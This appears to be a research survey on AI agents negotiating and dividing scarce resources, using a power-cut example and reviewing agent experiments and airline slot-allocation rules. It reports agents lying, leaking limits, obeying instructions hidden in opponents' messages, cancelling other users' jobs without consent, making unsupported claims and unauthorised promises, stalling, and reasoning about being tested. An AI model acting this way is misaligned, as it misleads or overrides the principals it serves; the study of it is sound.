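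Friendliness may help agents avoid failed talks. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated 180,098 times over a rental contract, a job and the price of furniture. A language model scored each prompt for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness and forcefulness.

Warm agents earned less per deal than cold ones, but they earned more overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got more out of completed deals but ended more talks in an impasse, so a study that counted only completed deals would overstate the benefit of dominance. The participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones in other ways, so warmth itself may explain only part of their agents' success.

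In a power cut, much of the harm from an impasse falls on the side that didn't choose the dominant agent. Suppose North can use a friendly agent that always gets a deal, or a dominant one that reduces North's cut from 30 to 25 MW but fails to get a deal in 10% of talks. If North picks the dominant agent, its average loss falls from $60,000 to $55,000, while South's rises from $150,000 to $182,500. North does better with the dominant agent as long as fewer than 20% of talks fail.

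### Mandates, consent and the price of a secret

An agent can negotiate a lower price and still be unfaithful to its principal. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent negotiated the price down from $1,000 to $900 and bought it.

SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the set of simulated disputes that produced Liu's findings on broken duties, tests for this kind of failure. When the mandate requires an agent to ask before accepting an offer, the agent asks its simulated principal in a private channel, and the principal approves any offer within its limit. The agent also needs the principal's consent to share some documents. Asking takes only one of the agent's ten turns, so the agent has little excuse for not doing it.

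In 30% of scenarios, the principal changes the mandate on the third turn by setting a stricter limit. Of the agreements reached after that change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. In another 10% of scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, and the agent should walk away.

To put a price on disclosure, Liu measures how much of the available gain an agent secures:

(*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*),

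where *v* is the value of the deal to the principal, *r* is the value at the principal's limit and *v*\* is the best value a faithful agent could get. The opponent follows fixed rules and offers exactly *r* once it learns the limit. In one dispute, an agent had an offer of a $140 credit from an internet provider. It asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would complain about anything below $145, and it got $145.

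Liu then ran each scenario twice with two small models, once with an added sentence that revealed the limit to the opponent. When both runs ended in a deal and the model hadn't already revealed the limit, it did about 0.3 worse on this scale with the sentence. Over the $230,000 range of payments that both regions could accept, a loss of 0.3 would add $69,000 to South's bill, though that is a worst case.

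False deadlines and invented legal limits from the opponent barely changed how often agents breached their duties, but instructions hidden in the opponent's messages raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points. Liu also tested protections on one model. A software check on binding steps stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't prevent leaks, because it didn't read the agent's messages. Stricter instructions reduced breaches but cut the share of talks that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. For North and South, that would mean resorting to the fallback much more often.

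### Which findings should hold for losses

If South can pay North, the power cut becomes a price negotiation, even though it starts with a loss. A stronger agent should therefore be able to move the payment in its principal's favour, as in Project Deal. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because prices for used bicycles are weak evidence about payments between utilities. Without payments, the regions' interests are directly opposed, and a stronger agent's advantage is less predictable. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when competition was high, more capable models no longer did steadily better.

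Revealing a limit should be just as damaging in either kind of negotiation. An agent that forgets to ask permission, or obeys an instruction hidden in a message, in one kind is likely to make the same mistake in the other.

Experiments need to test directly how often agents fail to agree when they are dividing harm. People reject more offers when dividing losses than when dividing gains, and language models learned from text that people wrote, so agents might do the same. They might also be so agreeable that the framing doesn't matter, or refuse to negotiate over who gets hurt. The effect of warmth is just as uncertain. Thanking the other side may help an agent sell a chair, but it could seem insincere in an argument over which hospital loses power.

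Honesty is also hard to predict. Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while models from xAI lied much less often. Agents may not report honestly even when honesty is their best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which bidders did best by bidding their true value. One model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one, although the second model's bids were usually close. The item still always went to the right bidder, but small errors could send a power cut to the wrong region if the two regions faced similar harm.

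### A test with North and South

A direct test could give agents the same power cut in two versions that lead to identical results.

| | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Supply at the start, North / South | 100 / 50 MW | 50 / 0 MW |
| What the agents divide | A 60 MW cut | 40 MW of restored power |
| If the talks fail | Each region loses 50 MW | No power comes back |
| Supply after an equal split | 70 / 20 MW | 70 / 20 MW |

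In the loss version, each region's cut would have to stay between 10 and 50 MW so that both versions offer the same choices. Any consistent difference in results would then come from how the choices are described.

Each version should pair two strong agents, two weak agents, and one of each. In the unequal pairs, the strong agent should represent each region in turn, because South has more to lose and a strong agent might do better for one region than for the other. Researchers could then compare the total loss, each region's share of it and the number of failed talks. If unequal agents divide the power similarly in both versions but fail more often in the loss version, existing studies would be a fair guide to who gets the better deal but not to how much harm the talks cause.

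A further round should allow side payments and remove the limits on each region's cut, so that the agents could find the $120,000 plan. The researchers could then see whether stronger agents find that plan more often, and how much of the saving they leave for a weaker opponent. They could also keep each region's costs private and add the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, to see whether agents report their true costs when lying gains them nothing.

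The mandates should sometimes clash. If North's and South's agents may each accept at most 20 MW on their own authority, neither can agree to a workable split without asking its principal. Walking away was the right answer in Liu's impossible disputes, but here it would cause a blackout that asking a principal might have prevented.

Experimenters could also vary what the power is for. The same $5,000 per megawatt could represent spoiled stock in one version and the cost of moving patients in another. An agent that bargains normally over the stock but gives in, stalls or refuses when patients are involved would be responding to the kind of harm rather than the amount.

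These talks are cheap to run, which helps because failures may be rare. Researchers would need nearly 800 talks in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failed talks from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. They should also vary the regions' sizes and costs, or they might only learn how a few models respond to one set of numbers.

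## Experiments in which AI agents share too few resources

In a real power shortage, agents for many regions would have to decide who goes without while supplies run down. Several experiments from 2026 resemble this more closely than one-to-one sales do. Their agents serve different users who need the same computing time, appointments or money, and there isn't enough for everyone.

Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. They tested up to five frontier models in each of four settings, with 77 scenarios in all:

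- 4 to 16 researchers share a budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and want more than it can cover.
- Four users each want a software fix approved before a release, but there are too few machines to test every fix in time.
- Urgent patients call the fully booked clinic, and any routine patient they displace needs another slot.
- A group orders food under a spending cap, or books lodging and has to divide the bill.

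In one budget scenario, four researchers together want 288 million tokens but share a budget of 100 million. Nadia's tests support a launch decision on Monday, Viktor's experiments are for a paper, Omar's checks are routine, and Rosa says her work can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically. If no agent stops any of them, they will use up the budget about a third of the way through, and none will finish. Stopping the least important jobs would let the others finish, so only the loss of the least important jobs is unavoidable harm.

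### One coordinator against an agent for each user

The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result when team members could message each other. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are Anthropic models.

| What the users share | Opus 5, coordinator / team | Sonnet 5, coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Release queue | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

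In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others could pay less. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

In the clinic, the gap between the teams and the coordinator depended on how the information arrived. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, teams using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.8% of cases and the coordinator in 96.8%. When the facts came in over several calls, the teams' rate fell to 56.9% and the coordinator's to 92.6%.

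Messages helped most where agents had no other way to learn about each other. Without messages, teams sharing the token budget reached 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, agents could also read shared patient notes, and silent teams did at least as well as messaging teams for four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases and messaging teams in 69.5%.

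### Stalling, overriding and false claims

As the budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Trimming the list of jobs would benefit everyone, but no one is assigned to do it.

The clinic's agents often avoided moving existing appointments. Opus 5 booked most of the urgent patients it failed for a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 more often offered a place on the waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Even when the facts came from several calls, some agent had all of them by the end in 80% of Opus 5's failures, so missing information wasn't its main problem.

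Other agents imposed losses too freely. In the budget setting, any agent could cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because some work had to stop. Judging agents by total harm would therefore favour those that cut other users' jobs without asking.

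In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support, in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. In the power cut, the equivalent would be an agent assuring everyone that South's hospitals had working generators without having been told this.

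These figures for false claims may be inaccurate because Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, including those from its own runs, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's. An unsupported claim may also be a careless guess rather than a lie. Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish that either the overrides or the false claims caused the teams' poor results.

Unread messages explain more of the failures. In the group orders and bookings, the user's request had almost always gone to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent committed before reading it. Agents that had read the request honoured it in 56% to 68% of runs, compared with 19% to 36% for those that hadn't. In re-runs of failed cases, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time when checkout was blocked until it had read its messages, compared with 46% without the block.

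### Telling the agents who should lose

Each setting had a remedy, and most remedies worked by settling in advance who should give way. In the clinic, the researchers told the Opus 5 teams to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, which raised their success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3%, but without these instructions.

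One experiment in the budget setting added a team leader with no jobs of its own. Leaders told to rank jobs strictly by value outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight. The comparison is again uneven, because every leader was warned against equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

A leader without guidance can make results worse. In the hardest release scenario, adding one lowered Opus 5's result from 65% of the best plan to 38%. Without a leader, telling the agents the release manager's order of priority raised the result to 97%. Sonnet 5's agents reached 95% only after they were also told that the last fix in the order was out.

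Separate agents can evidently carry out a division of losses quite well once someone has decided it. But the experiments don't test the hardest part, deciding the division, because the users had a manager who could rank their work and the researchers had assigned a value to every job. North and South have no such manager, and they would dispute the values. The lodging bookings do involve dividing a fixed cost, but the researchers measured only whether one user's request survived, not whether the shares were fair.

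### Bids, pleas of urgency and lasting deals

Rivals who meet repeatedly may develop their own rules. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents shared one machine. Each agent had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, which is almost impossible without running the original. Each had 1,000 credits to bid with and 25 minutes per task, and waiting in the queue counted toward the 25 minutes.

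Before each use of the machine, the agents announced the position and duration they wanted, the amount they would pay, and their reasons. They could then exchange private messages before each submitted a ranking. The scheduler combined the rankings into an order. The instructions made bids the main basis for the decision.

Bids were public, but remaining time and credits were private, so an agent could claim urgency without proof. Agents argued for putting the nearest deadline first in 30% of negotiation rounds when the model was Kimi-K3, but in only 3% when it was Opus 5. More general claims that were easy to make and hard to check appeared in up to 15% of rounds. For example, an agent that was going to lose anyway might describe its place in the queue as a concession. Kumar and colleagues counted how often agents used these arguments, but not how often the claims were false.

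Some agents with no time left admitted it and bid nothing. But a few agents using another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, reasoned privately that the situation might be a test of whether they would invent a bid, so their honesty is weak evidence of how they would behave when they thought nobody was checking.

Newer frontier models also made lasting arrangements alongside the auction, taking turns, repaying favours and giving up good positions to keep earlier promises. As one agent put it, "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Another proposed breaking ties by task number, and an agent later cited this as the group's established rule, although task number had nothing to do with need.

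GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when it could remember earlier rounds, and in none when it couldn't. The smaller models formed no coalitions. With three of the frontier models, a coalition shut out an agent with a similar claim in 2% to 6% of rounds. All five agents in a run used the same model, but in a mixed group, people with cheaper agents might be left out of coalitions.

The deals didn't always last, and agents shifted from favours to bidding wars later in a run. The typical winning bid rose from 300 to 875 credits with Kimi-K3 and from 350 to 625 with GLM-5.3. A larger budget helped some agents more than others. With 500 extra credits, a GLM-5.3 agent won 45% of rounds at first but only 11% once it had spent most of its money. With the same advantage, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, won 73% of rounds overall.

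During the first two tasks, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadlines bid more than twice as much as the others. By the third task they bid less than a third as much, apparently because they had learned when a task was hopeless. Bidding less may be sensible when a program can't be finished in time, but it would be alarming if South's agent stopped asking for power because its hospitals had only minutes of fuel left.

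Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these arrangements helped or hurt the group. No model completed any of its first tasks, and the experiment had no central scheduler for comparison. The experiment does show that agents will make promises to each other that their principals never authorised. An agent for North could give up power today in return for a favour that North's managers know nothing about.

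### Contracts that agents write for themselves

A written contract would make such promises visible, and software could enforce them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a board game for two agents. A player uses up a coloured chip for each square on the way to a goal and scores points for any chips left over. Each player has plenty of chips of one colour but none of the other player's colour, so they often need each other's help.

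In the basic version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces the promises. Across six models, agents did not keep 32% of their promises on average, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

With a coded contract, the game works like this:

1. Before play, the agents have up to eight turns to agree which squares each will pay for.
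2. A separate AI model turns the agreement into a machine-readable list of squares, payers and colours.
3. Both agents must accept the list.
4. When a player moves onto a listed square, software transfers the chip. A player who can't pay scores zero.

The coded contracts raised the players' combined reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 79% of games with a coded contract and 61% without one. A second kind of contract was written in ordinary language, and an AI judge interpreted it at every move. With these contracts, both players finished in only 46% of games, fewer than with no contract. This happened because the agents made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, more than because of the judge. The agents usually explained that the contract already covered those trades.

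On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This helped the group, but an agent loyal to the stronger player should have asked for something in return. A third version made this possible by letting players trade points. Wyse and colleagues found that stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

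For the power cut, a contract written in code could release South's payment once meters showed that North had taken the whole 60 MW. The game offers encouraging evidence that such a deal could be enforced, but less encouraging evidence that agents would reach one. Every board had enough chips for both players to finish, so neither player faced an unavoidable loss. The models were also fairly old, and each played only against a copy of itself.

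### Compromises over power and hospital beds

Two applied tests use more realistic cases, though neither has agents for the people who would suffer the loss. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) simulates a local power grid with two agents. One aimed to save money by running diesel generators and batteries, and the other aimed to save the fuel and charge the batteries in case of trouble. They chose settings for the same hour 20 times with each of three methods: direct talks, an AI mediator and a fixed formula.

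| Method | Cost agent's score | Resilience agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Average of opening positions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A score of 1 is an agent's ideal result. Direct talks consistently produced efficient settings, but their results varied most between trials and were often lopsided. Their average scores are fairly even, presumably because different trials favoured different sides. A party that negotiates only once could still get the worse side of a lopsided result.

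The formula takes a weighted average of the two proposals and gives more weight to an agent that has moved towards the previous average. If an agent's new proposal is half as far from that average as its opening one, its weight doubles. This rewards compromise, but it also rewards an extreme opening, which makes later movement seem like a bigger concession. Poudel and colleagues told the agents to open with their true ideal settings, so they didn't test whether agents would exploit this. No customer lost power in the simulation.

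In the hospital test in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents debated how to treat eight patients with three intensive-care beds, two ventilators and limited nursing time, so some patients had to go without. One agent had documents on an ethical theory, such as maximising total benefit or helping the worst-off. The other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain groups over people with greater clinical need. After three rounds, each agent submitted a final plan.

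The biased agents did not become fair. When the first agent was told to help the worst-off patient, its final plans met 59% of that patient's needs on average, while the biased agent's plans met 6%. The first agent's plans had met 67% against an unguided opponent, so it may have made some concessions to the biased one. Guidance was also an unreliable way to control the agents, since those told to prioritize disadvantaged patients did better for the worst-off patient than those told to focus on that patient.

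Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can produce a joint allocation fairer than either agent would reach alone. Their main results don't support this, because the researchers scored the two final plans separately and no single plan decides who gets a bed. They also scored generously, counting a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource.

### Opposed interests or poor communication

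Better messaging won't be enough if agents fail because their principals want incompatible things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) varied how far two agents' goals clashed to separate the effects of conflicting goals from those of poor communication. The agents drew on a common stock of resources for private projects. They could send up to five messages each before buying at the same time, and both got nothing if their purchases exceeded the supply.

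The table gives the average share of the best possible joint reward achieved by pairs of identical models. Both agents could get everything they wanted when their goals were compatible, but when their goals were most opposed, the best joint reward was only about half of what the two could have earned separately.

| | Compatible goals | Most opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 57% | 18% |
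| Messages | 87% | 63% |

Even when their goals did not conflict and they could talk, the agents achieved 13% less than was possible. Each model could solve the same problems alone with full information, so this shortfall came from poor coordination. When the agents had opposed goals, the shortfall rose to 37%. Conflict probably caused most of the increase, though agents also have more to explain when their goals conflict.

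Yao and colleagues then showed one pair of models both sides' projects from the start. Joint reward rose from 80% to 85% of the best possible, but the agents still abandoned agreements in 14% of rounds, down from 15%. Some seemed to forget a split they had proposed themselves, which is a communication failure. Others switched to a plan that was better for them after the other side had accepted, which is closer to cheating. The results don't show how common each problem is, but a coded contract would help with both.

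The agents also rarely took turns getting the larger reward, an obvious way to share losses over time when the best plan favours one side. The side with the larger reward changed every round in only 2.2% of the four-round games in which the projects stayed the same.

A group of agents can waste capacity even when no plans conflict and no promises are broken. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one last chance to each submit a job to one of two servers. The larger server had room for six jobs and the smaller for two, so at least one job had to fail. When the agents learned that the larger server was working again, all nine agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it, so three jobs failed and the smaller server went unused. The agents couldn't message each other, and they made the same choice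 because they had identical information.

With GPT-6.1 Sol, giving each agent a different random number, without saying how to use it, raised the average number of completed jobs from 6 to 7.25. Giving all the agents the same number didn't help. Ezaki and colleagues found a similar improvement with a Gemini model but no change with Haiku. Agents representing many similar regions could also all make the same demand unless something distinguishes them.

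Stalling, unread messages and crowding are therefore mostly failures of communication and organisation. Bidding wars and exclusive coalitions come from opposed interests. Taking over another user's job involves both, since the agent has a rival claim and hasn't obtained consent.

The experiments also differ in what happens when agents don't agree, which matters because most of North and South's avoidable harm comes from disagreement.

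| Experiment | Must someone go without? | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Paliskara and colleagues, token budget | Yes | Jobs use up the budget unfinished |
| Kumar and colleagues | Only one agent can run at a time | The scheduler sets the order |
| Wyse and colleagues | No | Players continue without a contract |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes, unless goals are compatible | Both get nothing if they ask for too much |
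| Poudel and colleagues, formula | Neither agent gets its ideal settings | The last weighted average applies |
| Chaki and colleagues | Yes | Two separate plans remain |

The game by Yao and colleagues has the fallback most like a blackout, and its agents ended up with that fallback in 25% of rounds when their goals were most opposed. Those agents ran on older models, were dividing rewards and could try again in the next round. None of the experiments with a real shortage let the users who got the resource pay those who went without, so they offer no evidence on whether a group of agents would find a plan like North taking the whole cut in return for payment from South.

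## How airlines and shipowners already share unavoidable losses

The agents in those experiments had to decide during the shortage who would go without. US airlines settle most of that question in advance. When fog or a storm limits how many planes an airport can land, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts a ground delay program, which holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later landing slot. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, the program is meant to provide an "equitable assignment of delays to all system users".

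The weather makes some delay unavoidable, but a landing slot that goes unused while flights are waiting adds avoidable harm.

### Ration-by-schedule and Compression

The FAA first divides the remaining slots by a procedure called ration-by-schedule. It lists the flights in order of their original scheduled arrival times, then gives each flight in turn the earliest free slot (Ball, Vossen and Hoffman, *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making*).

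Suppose three airlines, A, B and C, have six flights due five minutes apart, and the weather limits landings to one every ten minutes. Airline A then cancels its second flight, A2.

| Flight | Scheduled | Ration-by-schedule | A2 cancelled, everyone moves up | A2 cancelled, Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| B1 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 12:10 | 12:10 |
| A2 | 12:10 | 12:20 | – | – |
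| C1 | 12:15 | 12:30 | 12:20 | 12:20 |
| B2 | 12:20 | 12:40 | 12:30 | 12:40 |
| A3 | 12:25 | 12:50 | 12:40 | 12:30 |

Airline A still owns the 12:20 slot and may put another of its flights there, but A3 can't arrive before 12:25. The FAA's Compression algorithm fills the gap by trading:

1. It looks for a later flight of A's that could use the 12:20 slot, and finds none.
2. It looks for the first flight of any other airline that could use the slot. C1 moves up from 12:30.
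3. Airline A gets C1's old slot in exchange. A3 can use it, so it moves up from 12:50.
4. Airline A now owns the 12:50 slot, which nobody needs, so the algorithm stops.

Moving everyone up in order would save the same 30 minutes, but A would get only 10 of them. Compression gives A 20, which rewards it for cancelling early enough for others to use the slot.

Ball and colleagues identify two advantages of ration-by-schedule. An airline can't change the result through what it reports on the day, because the order comes from the published schedule. The rule also keeps the longest delays as short as possible, so shortening one flight's delay would leave another flight with a delay at least as long as the original.

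However, like the Texas formula for power cuts, it does not account for costs. A full jet and a half-empty commuter plane wait in the same queue, and an airline can move the jet up only by swapping it with another of its own flights.

Exemptions can also make the rule less fair. The FAA can't hold a flight already in the air, and it exempts flights from distant airports, so the remaining flights bear more of the delay. At Boston in early 2001, exemptions added about 11 and 18 minutes of delay per flight for two airlines. Ball and colleagues calculated that counting exempt flights against their own airline's share would reduce those figures to 2 and 5 minutes.

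*Ground Delay Program*, from the business aviation association NBAA, explains that a flight added after the original list is made still gets the average delay of the other flights arriving in the same 15 minutes, plus any wait for a free reserve slot.

### Why airlines used to keep quiet

Before the reform of the 1990s, the FAA used a method called Grover-Jack, which ordered flights by their latest estimated arrival times. The airlines supplied these estimates, and an airline could leave itself worse off by reporting honestly.

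*Optimization Model with Fairness Objective for Air Traffic Management* (Butler, 1998) gives an example with 11 flights and one landing every ten minutes. A mechanical fault delays the first flight from 7:00 to 7:30. If the airline reports the fault before the program starts, the flight drops behind seven others and lands at 8:10. The industry called this the double penalty, because the flight gets a weather delay on top of its mechanical one.

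If the airline says nothing, its first three flights get slots at 7:00, 7:10 and 8:00, instead of 7:00, 7:50 and 8:10. It can then rearrange them so that the late flight takes the 8:00 slot. If the airline is honest, its three slots are a total of 50 minutes later.

Cancellations had a similar problem. In another of Butler's examples, an airline's cancellation saves 35 minutes of delay in total, but that airline gets only 10 minutes and a rival gets 20. Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last?* (2012) recounts that airlines therefore withheld information, and some slots went unused because no other flight was ready to take them.

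The reform, called Collaborative Decision Making, changed both incentives. Ration-by-schedule ended the double penalty by letting an airline keep its original place in the queue when a flight was late. Compression gave the cancelling airline more of the benefit, 25 of the 35 minutes in Butler's example. *Enhancements to the FAA Ground-Delay Program Under Collaborative Decision Making* (2001) adds that airlines and the FAA began exchanging data in real time, whereas traffic managers had sometimes lacked current information before.

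Jensen (1999), in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, measured the results at four airports during the first nine months of 1998. The programs assigned 83,151 hours of delay. Airlines recovered 9.3% of that by cancelling flights and rearranging their own slots, and Compression recovered another 5.6%. Airlines could already rearrange their flights under the old method, so the 5.6% is a better measure of what the new rules added. It doesn't include any gain from more honest reporting, which may have been larger.

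### What Compression still gets wrong

*Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) showed that people in the industry were partly right to believe that Compression gave airlines good incentives. They had believed this for 15 years, but nobody had proved it.

An airline can't gain by misreporting when its flights could arrive. If it reports a time later than the true one, the flight either keeps the same slot or gets a worse one. If it reports an earlier time, the flight either keeps the same slot or gets one it can't reach. Here, "gain" means that at least one of the airline's flights lands earlier and none lands later.

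The first flaw concerns property rights. Airlines may use their slots as they like and ask to trade them, so Schummer and Vohra argue that no group of airlines should end up worse off than if its members had traded only among themselves. Economists say that an outcome with this property is in the core. Compression can violate it:

| Slot | Owner | Flight in the slot | Compression | A and B trade alone |
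|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Empty | C's flight | B's flight |
| 2 | B | Empty | B's flight | A's flight |
| 3 | C | C's flight | A's flight | C's flight |
| 4 | B | B's flight | Empty | Empty |
| 5 | A | A's flight, which can't land before slot 2 | Empty | Empty |

Airline A can't use the first slot, so the Compression algorithm gives it to airline C's flight, which is next in line. Airline A would rather have traded with airline B, which had a better slot to offer, but the algorithm doesn't take that preference into account.

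The second flaw is that an airline can gain by keeping a slot it can't use, for example by pretending a cancelled flight is still coming. Suppose A owns slots 1 and 3 of seven, both empty, and has one flight waiting in slot 6. If A releases both, Compression trades slot 1 for a late slot that is useless to A, and A's flight moves up to slot 5. If A hides that slot 1 is empty, the trades happen in a different order and its flight gets slot 4. In Schummer and Vohra's example, the other three flights then each land one slot later, so A's rivals lose more in total than A gains.

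Schummer and Vohra proposed a replacement called TradeCycle. Each flight points to the earliest slot it could use, and each occupied slot points to the flight in it. An empty slot points to its owner's next flight, or to the next flight of any airline if the owner has none left. When these links form a loop, each flight in it takes the slot it points to, and the process repeats with the remaining flights and slots. TradeCycle keeps the incentive to report arrival times honestly and always produces an outcome in the core, but an airline can still gain by hiding a slot.

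Airlines may find these flaws hard to exploit. Vohra told Kellogg Insight that airlines probably don't have time to form trading groups during a storm. Schummer pointed out that an airline would have to run the computations to find a slot worth hiding, and that the FAA would eventually notice that the plane had never taken off. The risk of detection still applies to AI agents, but the other two obstacles are much weaker. Software could test every possible false report in moments and contact rivals just as fast, so exploiting a loophole that human dispatchers never bothered to look for could become routine.

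### Efficiency conflicts with honesty

Compression also misses trades that would help everyone, because it doesn't account for what delays cost. An airline might accept an hour's delay for a small plane to bring a full one in ten minutes earlier. Schummer and Abizada (2017), in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*, asked whether a rule could make all such trades without side payments or leaving any airline worse off than with its initial slots.

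They proved that any such rule must sometimes reward each of these kinds of behaviour:

- delaying a flight on purpose, or reporting that it will be late;
- lying about what delays cost;
- keeping a slot that the airline can't use.

Full efficiency conflicts with each of the three incentives separately, so giving up two of them doesn't rescue the third.

One of their examples shows why. Airlines A and B have five flights, and each flight's delay cost is per slot.

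| Slot | Flight | Earliest possible slot | Cost of each slot's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's first | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A's first | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | A's second | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | A's third | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | B's second | 4 | 3 |

Airline B wants slot 4 for its second flight and can offer slot 1 in return. Two trades are efficient and acceptable to both airlines. In one, B's first flight drops to slot 2, and B gains 2 units and A gains 1. In the other, that flight drops to slot 3, so two of A's flights move up, and B gains only 1 unit while A gains 5.

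Whichever trade the rule picks, one airline gains by lying. If the rule picks the expensive trade, B can claim that its first flight's delay costs 2 per slot instead of 1. The expensive trade would then seem to leave B worse off, so the rule would have to pick the cheap one. If the rule picks the cheap trade, A can claim that moving its first flight up is worth only 1.5, which makes the cheap trade look unacceptable to A.

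Hiding a slot works similarly. Suppose a three-way trade would help A and B but hurt C, and either A or B could compensate C with an empty slot. If A hides its empty slot, B has to give up its own.

This partly justifies the FAA's practice of not asking airlines about delay costs. Schummer and Abizada kept that restriction and designed an alternative to Compression that deals with cancellations better. They call it Deferred Acceptance with Self-Optimization, or DASO:

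1. Each slot goes first to its owner. The owner keeps the earliest slots its flights can use and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected slot goes to the next airline on a priority list fixed in advance for that slot. That airline may take it and release a worse one.
3. This continues until no airline wants any of the rejected slots.
4. Each airline arranges its own flights within the slots it holds.

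Under DASO, no airline can gain by postponing the report of a cancellation. If it postpones one, every flight of every airline gets either the same slot or a later one. Cancelling a flight never makes any remaining flight later. In the seven-slot example, A's flight gets slot 4 or slot 5, depending on which airline has priority for slot 4, and hiding the first slot makes no difference.

DASO still isn't fully efficient, because it never compares one airline's delay costs with another's. An airline can sometimes gain by misreporting an arrival time, but only by delaying at least one of its own flights to speed up another. Someone also has to write the priority lists. Schummer and Abizada suggest rotating or randomising them, or favouring airlines that have suffered more delay, but their theory doesn't determine which is fairest.

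### Trading slots for reusable credits

Side payments would let airlines show how much a delay costs them, but the industry has avoided them. Schummer and Vohra list several reasons: flights to small communities might be priced out, airlines might hoard slots to sell them, and each bid would reveal what a slot is worth to the bidder.

In *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (October 2026), Kim, Su and colleagues proposed using credits instead. An airline earns credits by giving up landing slots and can spend the credits later the same day. They have no value outside the system.

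Credits don't avoid the theoretical obstacles. Kim and colleagues proved that no mechanism of this kind can always guarantee all of the following:

- The outcome is efficient.
- Honest bidding is each airline's best policy on average.
- No airline does worse than it would without trading.
- An airline that doesn't trade keeps at least its existing share of all credits.

The proof applies Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem to a buyer and a seller of one slot, with credits in place of money. The last condition replaces the theorem's ban on outside subsidies. An operator could always create extra credits to make a trade go through, but that would reduce the buying power of every airline outside the trade.

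The mechanism keeps the last two guarantees and gives up certainty about the first two. It divides the day into blocks of time and, when capacity falls, reduces every airline's slots in the same proportion. If capacity halves, an airline with five scheduled slots is entitled to 2.5. It then pays

(slots received − slots entitled to) × price.

If two airlines are each entitled to 2.5 slots and the price is 10 credits per slot, an airline that takes four slots pays 15 credits, and one that takes a single slot receives 15. Entitlements can therefore be fractional even though slots can't be divided.

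An auction sets the price. The mechanism splits the airlines into groups, and in each group the price rises from zero until the airlines want no more slots than the group has. The lowest of the groups' prices then applies to everyone. If the airlines in a group want more slots than it has at that price, each first gets up to its entitlement, rounded down, and the rest go to airlines in a random order.

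An airline can gain from a false bid only if the bid changes the common price. Having more groups may make that less likely, but it may also make it more likely, because a single bid matters more in a small group.

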